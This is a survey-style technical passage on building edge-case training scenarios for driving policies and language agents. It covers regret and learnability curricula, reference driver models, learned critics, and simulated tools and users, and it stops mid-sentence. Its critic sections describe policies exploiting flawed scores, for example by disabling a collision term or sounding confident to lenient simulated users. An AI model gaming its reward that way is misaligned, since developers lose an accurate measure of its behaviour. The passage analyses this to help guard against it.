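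A crash is avoidable if a competent driver could have prevented it. To check this, developers put a reference driver into the same situation. The reference driver is a model of how a competent driver would react.

Novelty is how much a situation differs from those the policy has already practised. Developers can measure the distance to the most similar earlier case, or check whether the new case leads the agent to states and actions that were rare in earlier rollouts. *SPADE* (2026) reviews CENIE, a 2024 method that combined a novelty score based on rare states and actions with an estimate of regret. The two together performed better than either alone. Novelty on its own would favour random noise, because noise never repeats.

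The last criterion is usefulness for learning, meaning how much the policy could still improve by practising the case. Regret and learnability are the two main ways to measure it.

### Regret and learnability

The regret of a policy π in a case θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that case. Learnability applies to tasks that end in success or failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, explain the product as the chance that a rollout provides a success to learn from, times the room left for improvement.

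The table compares these measures in four driving cases, with a return of 1 for getting through safely and 0 for a crash.

| Case | Success rate p | Best achievable | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: an empty, straight road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unavoidable crash: a car pulls out 3 m ahead at 15 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved: a cut-in that the policy survives every other time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
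| Impossible physics: a lorry appears out of nowhere on top of the car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking cases by failure rate puts the unavoidable crash and the impossible lorry at the top, although no policy can learn to survive either. Ranking by regret or by learnability favours the cut-in, which the policy handles about half the time.

Rutherford and colleagues tried ranking levels (training cases) by failure rate in a simulated robot-navigation task. When they ranked only levels they knew were solvable, the failure rate was close to the true regret, and the resulting policies were among the most robust. Training went badly when they ranked all randomly generated levels, because the unsolvable ones came first.

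A solvable case that the policy has never solved has a regret of 1, the highest possible, but a learnability of 0. Learnability is noisy when developers estimate p from a few rollouts. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, which would put the case's estimated learnability at 0.

Neither measure can replace a plausibility check. If the simulator overstates wet-road friction, as in the earlier braking example, a stop that might never succeed on a real road can succeed in half the rollouts and get the same scores as the half-solved cut-in.

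### PAIRED and the origin of regret-based generation

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for every case, which nobody has in a complex task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a way to estimate it and to generate cases at the same time. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A generator builds a level, such as a maze. The protagonist, which is the policy the developers want, makes several attempts at it, and so does a second policy, the antagonist. The generator's reward is

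(antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

A generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failures could wall off the goal. In PAIRED, the generator gets no reward for doing this, because the antagonist fails too. If the task gives a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores more in easy mazes, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. As the protagonist improves, the mazes get harder.

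Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies in mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's policies reached the goal in 40% of attempts in one maze and 18% in another. Policies trained against a generator that only sought failures reached it in 10% and 0%, and policies trained with randomly placed walls never reached either goal. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each. But the expected problem with seeking failure also appeared in a further experiment, where an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the failure-seeking adversary could use its full strength, the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

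Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which each team plays optimally, the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret. In tasks with a clear line between success and failure, it then succeeds on every solvable level, provided that a single policy could solve them all. But training may never reach this equilibrium. The antagonist is also still learning, so a solvable level that neither policy solves gets a score of zero, just like an impossible one.

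### Whether the estimates measure regret

Later methods mostly dropped the antagonist. They generate random levels, score each with an estimate of regret that takes little compute, and replay the levels with the highest scores. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus the return it predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages how far the agent's results exceeded its predictions.

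Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates on 2,500 levels of their navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored high. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent, which sees only distance readings from its surroundings, predicts its own return too poorly for either estimate to work.

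Their alternative measures learnability directly. It tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), trains for 50 updates on an even mix of these and new random levels, then repeats the search. To test the result, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each policy did worst, and ran that policy on them again. The second run matters because some levels look hard in the first run only because of bad luck.

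The new method was the most robust in all four settings tested. With a single robot, every method had about the same success rate across all levels, and the new method's advantage appeared only in the hardest ones. An average over ordinary cases would have missed this advantage, and testing edge-case training on ordinary driving could miss its benefits in the same way.

Learnability is not always the best score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) used mazes in which the agent sometimes has to fetch a key and open a door. Only a small share of random mazes require the key, and these are the hardest to learn. Selecting by learnability did poorly in this setting, perhaps because learnability depends on whether the agent reached the goal but not on what happened on the way.

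Mead and colleagues instead score levels by looking for moments when a rollout turned out worse than the agent predicted. If the agent judged its position promising and then failed, a better policy could probably have done more. This score, which they call maximised negative advantage, did better than MaxMC and positive value loss with each of the level-selection methods they tested. But unsolvable levels would also score highly if the agent were overoptimistic, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard.

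Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses learnability to choose among generated levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the choice of levels changes the policy and the policy's behaviour changes the next choice, so developers have to keep recomputing the scores whichever measure they use. Most of this evidence comes from mazes and other small simulated worlds, where a computer can check whether a path to the goal exists, but there is no such simple check for traffic.

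### Reference drivers

In driving, a reference driver can play the antagonist's role. If it avoids a crash that the policy does not, the policy has something to learn. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for the approval of automated driving systems, applies the same idea. It uses driver models to separate preventable traffic situations from unpreventable ones, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre.

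Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends heavily on the driver model. Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model, based on one paragraph of the regulation, that reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of 10 × 0.35 + 10²/(2 × 6), or 11.8 m, when its reaction time starts. The regulation's "competent and careful" driver model takes 1.15 seconds to react and another 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.6 m/s², so it needs about 21 m. With a gap of 15 m, the crash is avoidable only under the first model.

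In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared two of the regulation's models with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking and reran each event with each model in control. The competent and careful model usually braked later than the human had and crashed in three of the 38 events. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, braked much earlier than the humans and may react too strongly to small sideways movements.

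Used as a critic, the competent and careful model would have discarded three useful cases as unavoidable crashes. The Fuzzy Safety Model could make the opposite error and count crashes as the policy's fault when only an unusually cautious driver would have avoided them. The 38 events cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because the human driver avoided a crash in every one.

One of Waymo's own reference drivers, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), models how quickly a sober driver who is watching the road would respond. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's driving software in simulations of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo, which developed both the software and the benchmark, reports that the software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the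 risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, but the software's injury risk was lower in every event. Waymo (2022) describes also comparing each new version of its software with earlier ones.

The newer model, ReD (for "reference driver"), also chooses between braking and swerving. Schumann and colleagues, a team from TU Delft and Waymo, published it in *Nature Communications*. At each moment, the model works as follows:

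1. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow the traffic rules.
2. It calculates how badly its current plan would turn out and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
3. Once the total passes a threshold, it samples new plans and picks the best compromise between avoiding a collision, keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking or steering too hard.

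The time needed to reach the threshold produces a humanlike delay. When Schumann and colleagues removed this mechanism, the model reacted much faster than people do.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on two scenarios, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light into the driver's path. In each of two variants, they compared 96 simulated runs of the model with 26 people in a driving simulator. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. Both the model and the people avoided most crashes when the other car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed when it had not.

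In the oncoming-car scenario, the model also reproduced human failures. When the other car crossed at a medium angle, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%. A version that predicted a single path for the other car avoided every crash.

A critic based on ReD would therefore rate this scenario as mostly unavoidable, although the car could physically have escaped. That rating is reasonable for judging whether a policy drives at least as well as a careful person, but less suitable for choosing training cases, because a policy that considers more options than a person could learn to avoid the crash. The method of Seyam and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it computes escape paths with the attacker's path already known. A swerve that works in hindsight might cause a crash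 if the oncoming car returned to its lane. Developers could instead check whether one manoeuvre works across several likely continuations of the scenario.

ReD is also limited because it reacts to only one other vehicle, which does not react to it, and because its reaction times vary less than people's. It may therefore be too definite about cases that some careful drivers would survive and others would not. Waymo (2026) uses ReD to assess its cars and notes that the model needs no human annotation and could run on thousands of scenarios.

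### Scoring the agent's conduct

Once a case is in the training set, the critic has to score what the agent does in it. The NAVSIM benchmark uses fixed rules. As *NTR* (2026) describes, it combines them as

score = (product of hard checks) × (weighted average of behaviour terms).

The hard checks cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. A zero on any check makes the whole score zero. The behaviour terms include progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort.

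Another type of score compares the planned path with human judgments. For each scene in *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo data set of rare situations, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A policy whose path stays close to one of them gets that path's rating. If the path is further away, the score falls exponentially with distance, but never below 4. A path that resembles none of the three can therefore score 4 whether it is a sensible alternative or leads into a wall.

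Scores often reward what is easy to measure. The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive scores comfort as the share of moments in which the car moves smoothly. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, across eight models, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. Measuring comfort per distance travelled instead of per unit of time reduced the correlation to 0.06. Among twenty published methods, the one with the best comfort score was one of the weakest drivers. The score's limits for braking and steering also came from ordinary human driving, while Bench2Drive consists of emergencies in which hard braking is often correct. A policy trained on this score would learn to stop and wait, or to brake too gently.

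### Comparing scores with human ratings

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic scores match human judgment. Annotators reviewed moments from recordings of people driving that the rules of NAVSIM's second version had scored low, and judged whether the driving was reasonable in that situation. For example, a driver might leave the lane to get around an obstacle. The annotators called 76.7% of the 1,083 two-second clips in the test set reasonable.

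The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Critic | AUC |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM's rules | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, a general model | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 48.6% |
| Classifier trained on the human labels | 58.4% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% |

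Accuracy alone is a poor test of a critic. At one cut-off, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators on 76.7% of clips, but a critic that called every clip reasonable would have the same accuracy.

DriveJudge combines a vision-language model with fixed rules. The model selects which of seven rules apply to a scene, code calculates a score for each, and the final score is their weighted average. To train the model, Sun and colleagues assumed that if people found a clip reasonable but a rule scored it low, the rule did not apply to that clip. A classifier also trained on human labels did little better than the unmodified rules, so combining learned judgment with exact measurement seems to matter more than the labels alone.

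Sun and colleagues deliberately chose clips on which NAVSIM's rules were likely to be wrong, so the rules would probably agree with people more often in ordinary traffic. DriveJudge has a weakness as a training signal. Its formula treats the collision check as one term in the average, and the model can switch that term off. A policy might find situations in which the model wrongly does so. A hard collision check that no model can disable would prevent this.

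Sun and colleagues did not test whether policies trained with DriveJudge drive better on real roads. They list such a test as one way to evaluate a driving score, but say it is often too expensive and impractical.

### Errors shared by the critic and the simulator

A critic can catch a simulator's error only if it does not make the same one. Suppose a simulator gets one scene in ten wrong. If a critic with independent errors misses a tenth of these, 1% of all scenes contain an undetected error. If the critic learned from the same dry-road recordings as the simulator, it might miss all of them, and the figure would be 10%. The next round of training cases also leaves out any kind of failure that the critic never flags.

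Critics often share components or training data with the world model. Liu and colleagues built their reward predictor into the world model, and Guo and colleagues trained their separate judge on the robot's rollouts too. The average accuracy of such a critic does not show whether it makes its remaining errors on the same cases as the world model.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs. Running each program can take hours, so some agents choose between two programs by having a language model predict how each would perform. Lee and colleagues prove that such a prediction adds no evidence, because the model computes it from information the agent already has. A judge that relies on the prediction therefore cannot beat the best possible judge of the original information, although working through a prediction may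 still help an imperfect judge.

A prediction can also be systematically misleading. In an example by Lee and colleagues, one program succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. Each run also logs ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse one. A simple model that fits a single rate to each program's whole log gets 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so it always picks the worse one. A video simulator could fail similarly if it uses most of its capacity on trees and buildings and little on the gap between two cars.

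Their alternative is a critic trained on the real results of 5,000 pairs of programs. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53 to 62% for general language models. Some programs appeared in both the training and test pairs, and accuracy was 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training. This is good evidence for training critics on real outcomes, but it does not show how much a separate base model would help with the same training data.

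Waymo keeps its critic separate from its driving software, which might otherwise end up evaluating its own driving. In the car, another independent system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's account gives no error rates for the critic or the in-car checker.

### Critics under optimization

A critic that works well on ordinary behaviour can fail once a policy or a case generator trains against it, because reinforcement learning repeatedly selects for high scores, and the highest scores tend to be overestimates. Suppose a critic's score is the true quality of a rollout plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 rollouts, the error is about 2.3 on average, which is half of the score.

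Mead and colleagues found that two estimates of regret, MaxMC and positive value loss, did poorly when a generator learned to maximize them directly, although both had worked reasonably well in earlier research for choosing among random levels. Training pushes a generator toward levels that exploit flaws in the score, which random levels seldom do.

Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a better critic. Lee and colleagues calculated that, under idealized assumptions, a critic that picks the better of two programs 79.4% of the time can find as good a program among 8 candidates as a critic with 61.5% accuracy can find among 907.

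Simple rules, such as the zero score for levels that the agent has never solved, can block exploits that developers already know about. To find new ones, people have to rate fresh rollouts from the current policy, especially those that the critic scores highest, and developers must keep these ratings out of the critic's training. The number of ratings limits what such a check can detect. The test set of Sun and colleagues contains about 252 clips of unreasonable driving. A critic that recognized all of them could still miss up to 1.2% of such clips, at 95% confidence. The clips all show human drivers, so they contain none of the exploits that a policy might learn by training against the critic.

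## Experiments with simulated users and tools for language agents

A driving simulator has to predict how vehicles move, while a simulator for an airline's customer-service agent has to reproduce the behaviour of software and a person. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and the agent calls a cancellation tool. The simulator has to return the tool's reply, which may be a confirmation or an error message. It also has to track the hidden state behind that reply, so that a cancelled booking still shows as cancelled when the agent looks it up later. Finally, it has to simulate the customer, who may give the wrong booking number or change their mind.

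### Executable copies and invented replies

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls any model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions as text a "text world model". Some of these models use program code to compute the next state, while others use a language model to generate it.

An executable copy of an application keeps its records in a database, and its tools are ordinary functions that read and change those records. A cancelled booking therefore stays cancelled, and a script can check at the end of a task whether the database is in the correct state. But someone has to write the functions and fill the database for every application.

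A language model can simulate tools given only a description of them and some examples. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) show a model answering a request for a passenger's profile without access to any database. It reasoned that the profile should match the reservation already mentioned in the conversation, then made up an email address, a date of birth and a payment card. The reply was usable, but the model must now give the same card whenever the agent asks, and the card is recorded only in the conversation history.

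Web pages are harder to simulate, because a page can run to thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few elements. Some world models therefore predict only the change. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, descriptions of the change work about as well as full pages for choosing the next click. However, one comparison found that these descriptions deteriorated fastest as plans got longer.

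### Four experiments and their real data

Four recent projects trained agents on simulated tools. In Simia (Li, Inan and colleagues), a language model generates the tools' replies. DreamGym, presented in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), does the same but first trains the model on recorded interactions. Word2World (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains its model on many more recorded interactions than DreamGym. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds executable environments instead of having a model generate the replies.

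| Project | Real data | Where the data entered | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia | 76 to about 5,000 example trajectories per benchmark | Examples in the simulator's prompt | Benchmark software, in one case with a simulated customer |
| DreamGym | Public recordings of agents; in one variant, 5,000 further steps | Fitting the simulator; the further steps trained the policy | Benchmark software |
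| Word2World | 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories per environment | Fitting the simulator | Benchmark software |
| Agent-World | Tool descriptions, product documents and data from the web | Building the databases and tools | Benchmark software, including copies of commercial applications, and simulated customers |

The "real" environments in the first three projects are benchmarks, such as a text-only household or an online shop made for research. No project used data from a deployed agent, and no real customers took part in the tests. The results are therefore evidence about the training methods, not about how the agents would perform at an actual airline.

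### Training on invented replies

Simia turns a few recorded trajectories into many new ones:

1. A language model checks that each recorded example is complete, logical and correctly formatted.
2. A prompt combines one example with the tool descriptions, the rules of the task and the required format.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini, two OpenAI models, writes an entire new trajectory in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the replies.
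4. Fixed rules repair broken formatting and discard trajectories that call tools that do not exist.

The last step checks the form of a trajectory, but not whether the real software would have given the replies it contains. Li, Inan and colleagues then trained small open models to imitate the agent's side of the trajectories.

On τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, the open model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 23.8% of tasks before training. Training on about 5,000 recorded examples raised this to 35.7%, and training on 90,000 trajectories generated from them raised it to 49.3%. Training on the generated data also beat training on the recorded examples by 14.4 percentage points on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, but by only 2.0 points on the AgentBench tasks.

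At least three differences could explain these gains. The generated sets were much larger, their tasks were more varied, and a strong model wrote the agent's actions as well as the replies. One experiment removed the size difference by using equal amounts of recorded and generated data. Training on generated trajectories then worked about as well as training on recorded ones for OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better for τ²-Bench. The OfficeBench result is the easiest to interpret because o4-mini also produced the recorded trajectories there. Much of the benefit on that benchmark probably came from having 30,000 trajectories instead of 76.

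Li, Inan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on OfficeBench to compare training with real and simulated software. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained on generated trajectories. In the simulated condition, o4-mini generated all of the software's replies and judged at the end whether the agent had succeeded.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
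|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Agents trained in the simulation did at least as well as agents trained in the real software, although the simulation can hardly have been more accurate. A case from the training runs suggests that its more detailed error messages helped. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message, while o4-mini explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent could use this explanation to correct itself and reach the reward. Such explanations help an agent learn what to pay attention to, but an agent could also come to rely on them, and the real software never gives them. That did not happen in this test, since the final scores come from the real software.

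Because o4-mini was both simulator and critic, it could also make the same error in both roles. If it wrongly confirmed in a simulated tool reply that a meeting had been moved, it would probably reward the agent for the move too.

### DreamGym and the cost of real steps

DreamGym's simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues trained it on recorded steps. For each step, another language model had explained why the action led to the next state. When an agent trains in it, the simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar past experiences. It reasons about what the agent's action would do, then writes a simplified version of the next state. In a web shop, for example, it lists the products on the page and leaves out the HTML.

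It also creates new tasks by modifying those on which the agent's results vary most. For tasks that end in success or failure, this variance is the learnability score p(1 − p), but here p is the success rate in the simulator, so a task the agent solves about half the time there may be impossible or trivial on the real website.

Chen and colleagues trained three open models with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, both in the benchmark software and in the simulator. In a third condition, called DreamGym-S2R, they trained the models first in the simulator and then for 5,000 steps in the benchmark software. The table shows success rates averaged over the six combinations of model and algorithm.

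| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulator only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The main claim for training in a simulator first is a relative improvement of over 40% with less than 10% of the real data. Only the results on WebArena, a set of realistic websites, support it. The success rate there nearly doubled, but from a very low level. The sites are slow and hard to reset, so ordinary reinforcement learning barely works on them. The average relative improvement was 9% on WebShop and 2% on ALFWorld, the text-only household, and results got slightly worse in three of the twelve comparisons on these two benchmarks. Matching the result of 80,000 real steps with 5,000 would still be valuable where each step is expensive.

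The count of real steps also leaves out the recordings used to fit the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested simulators fitted to between 2,000 and 20,000 recorded steps. Including 20,000 recorded steps would bring the total to 25,000 real steps, or 31% of the 80,000 instead of 6%. However, the recordings were already public, and one simulator can train many policies.

Removing the task generator lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered it by similar amounts, to 55.8% and 7.3%.

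### One thousand simulated trajectories against one thousand real ones

For Word2World, Li, Wang and colleagues trained agents to imitate 1,000 successful trajectories from the benchmark software and others to imitate 1,000 from a world model. In SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory, the two kinds of agent did equally well, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. On WebShop, the world model's trajectories were also about as useful as the benchmark's.

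The world model that produced the simulated trajectories was trained on 40,000 real ones in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. The experiment therefore shows that a well-fitted world model can produce good training data, but not that using 1,000 simulated trajectories reduces the number of real ones needed by 1,000. A developer with 40,000 real trajectories could also train the agent directly on the successful ones. The world model becomes worthwhile when it can generate situations that the real trajectories lack, or when several agents can learn from it.

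Li, Wang and colleagues checked the world model by having agents solve tasks inside it and then repeating the same actions in the real software. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the rate agents achieved when working in the real software from the start. This ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.91 in SciWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to generate search results for a large catalogue. When they supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Using real search results and simulating the rest may therefore be a good compromise.

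They also tested coverage with the amount of data fixed, training one SciWorld model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. The ratio hardly changed for the four agents that contributed to the mixed data (0.81 and 0.79). It rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on average for four others, and from 0.49 to 0.81 for the weak agent GPT-4o-mini. The last figure rests on few successes, since GPT-4o-mini solved only about one task in eight. But the pattern fits Ross and Bagnell's theory of coverage, because a weak agent (as most are at the start of training) makes mistakes that GPT-4o's trajectories seldom contain.

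### Agent-World's executable environments

Dong and colleagues had language models write the software as well as the tasks:

1. They collected descriptions of real tools and products. Many came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.
2. A research agent searched the web for matching data, stored it as a database and expanded it over several rounds.
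3. A coding agent wrote tools to read and change the database, together with tests for each tool. Tools that ran and passed more than half of their tests stayed in.
4. For some tasks, a program chained tool calls together and ran them to obtain the correct answer, and a language model then wrote a request that led to this answer. For others, a language model wrote the request first, then a program to solve it and another to check the result.
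5. A test agent tried each task five times. Tasks that it solved at least twice stayed in.

This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Because the tools run as code, their results stay consistent with their earlier actions. They can still differ from the original tools, because the coding agent had a description of each original but not its source code. The threshold in step 3 also lets through tools that fail nearly half of their own tests.

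After training in Agent-World's environments, Qwen3-14B improved from 3.4% to 13.3% on MCP-Mark, a difficult benchmark of work in common applications. Most of the improvement came from tasks with the database program Postgres (9.5% to 38.1%) and with files (3.3% to 16.6%). The score stayed at 4.4% on GitHub tasks and rose from 0% to 3.6% on tasks with the note-taking application Notion. Agent-World's environments consist of databases and files, so the agent seems to have improved most on software that resembles them.

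The average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments increased from none to almost 2,000, with smaller gains after the first 500. Dong and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on invented replies. It did fairly well on τ²-Bench, at 31.8%, but scored 23.9% on the broader tool-use benchmark BFCL V4, compared with 40.4% for Qwen3-8B without any such training. This suggests that training on invented replies can damage other skills, though the models differed in more than the type of simulator.

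### Simulators that change with the agent

Several of these methods update the training world as the agent improves, a process their developers call co-evolution. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* likewise describes a feedback loop that improves the world model once it is in use. The important question is what enters the loop in each round.

In Agent-World, the agent attempts new tasks in a sample of environments after a period of training. A diagnosis agent reads the records of its failures, identifies the environments where it did worst, and describes what went wrong, such as calling a tool with the wrong arguments. The system then expands the databases of those environments, generates tasks that target these weaknesses, and continues training. Two rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL V4 and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the Postgres tasks. The same procedure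 also improved an agent from another project, from 47.6% to 50.0% on BFCL V4 and from 9.5% to 15.1% on the Postgres tasks.

Dong and colleagues compared each round with the previous one, not with an agent trained equally long on new tasks chosen at random, so part of the improvement may come simply from more training. Seyam and colleagues used a stricter control in their driving experiments, with scenes aimed at another policy.

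DreamGym's simulator looks up stored experiences when it predicts the next state. The collection starts with real recordings and grows with new trajectories. In the simulator-only condition, the simulator generates these trajectories itself. They keep its examples close to what the current policy does, but they cannot correct the simulator's mistakes. A web page that it predicts wrongly may even become an example for a later prediction.

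SPA, another method in the survey, is closer to recalibration. It lets the agent act in the real environment, then replaces the states the agent predicted wrongly with the ones that occurred. Jiang and colleagues compared new data collected with the old policy to new data collected with the improved one. Repeating that comparison with language agents would take little time, because software is much faster to reset than a robot.

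### Tool failures as edge cases

An agent can't learn to recover from errors if its simulated tools always work. Language models can write error messages as easily as confirmations. DreamGym's simulator responds to an invalid action with a failure state and no reward. Word2World kept GPT-4o's failed trajectories so that its world model could learn what happens after a mistake.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) generates failures more systematically, but for testing agents rather than training them. In one example, a simulated student tries to reschedule an exam. The student's rescheduling tool is a stand-in that returns prepared replies, with data in the format of the real database and error messages copied from the real interface. The request can fail because the exam starts within an hour, the new location is in an unsupported country, or this type of exam can't be moved. The student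 then asks the customer-service agent for help. Developers can test all these cases without touching a real student's account.

How much an agent gains from practising on such failures is still unknown. Simia, DreamGym and Agent-World all include failed tool calls in training, but none compares otherwise identical agents trained with and without them. The closest evidence is Simia's OfficeBench experiment, in which more informative error messages seemed to help.

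### Simulated users that agree too easily

A language model told to play a customer tends to be patient, clear and easily satisfied. An agent that trains with such a customer can score well by sounding confident, even if its answer is wrong. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far errors in a user simulator can distort an agent's score:

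|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1}].

J_real and J_sim are the agent's expected returns with real and simulated users, H is the number of turns, and R_max is the largest possible reward in one turn. δᵢ is the simulator's average error at turn i, again measured as an L1 distance between the probabilities of possible replies. Early errors have larger weights because they affect the rest of the conversation. With seven turns and an error of 0.1 at each, the weights add up to 28, so the bound is 2.8 R_max, compared with a maximum return of 7 R_max. Doubling the number of turns raises the bound to 10.5 R_max.

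This is the simulation lemma for conversations of fixed length. If the agent can earn a reward at every turn, the bound grows with the square of the length. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the end result in their experiments, so the same argument gives a bound of R_max times the sum of the errors, which grows in proportion to the length. In the seven-turn example, this bound is 0.7 R_max. It is very cautious, because people can phrase the same request in many ways and every difference in wording counts as an error.

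The errors δᵢ are defined over the current policy's conversations with real users, so they can grow as the policy changes. But Wang and colleagues fitted their simulator only once, before training the agent.

The aligned simulator is Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to reproduce the user's side of recorded conversations when given the correct answer to the task. The agent, a small model called Gemma-3-4B, was trained to help with mathematics problems and edit documents. The mathematics score is the share of correct answers. The editing score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three evaluation runs.

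| Training | Mathematics | Document editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Simulator without fine-tuning | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Aligned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The danger was clearest in document editing, where training with the unaligned simulator made the agent worse than it had been before training and lengthened its conversations from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. Aligning the simulator prevented this damage, but the resulting agent was barely better than one trained on recorded conversations. In mathematics, training through conversation with either simulator helped, and the aligned one's 2.2-point advantage is within the variation between runs.

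No people took part in these experiments, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as fitting the simulator to human behaviour. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all the conversations used for fitting (1,860 for mathematics and 16,028 for editing). It also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The results therefore show that an agent does better when its training simulator resembles the simulator used to test it. This supports the theorem's general point, but doesn't show that the aligned simulator resembles people. OpenAI's deployment simulation and a human study on τ-bench address the separate question of how well simulated conversations predict real ones.

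Conversations between people and assistants are available for fitting simulated users. For example, one project in the survey trained a language model on 384,000 of them to write the person's messages instead of the assistant's.

### Personas fitted to real conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) introduces Persona Policies, which make simulated users more like difficult real users. A persona is a set of extra instructions for the language model that plays the user. It changes how the user communicates but not what they want, so the benchmark can still check whether the agent completed the task.

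A program generates the personas, and a search improves the program:

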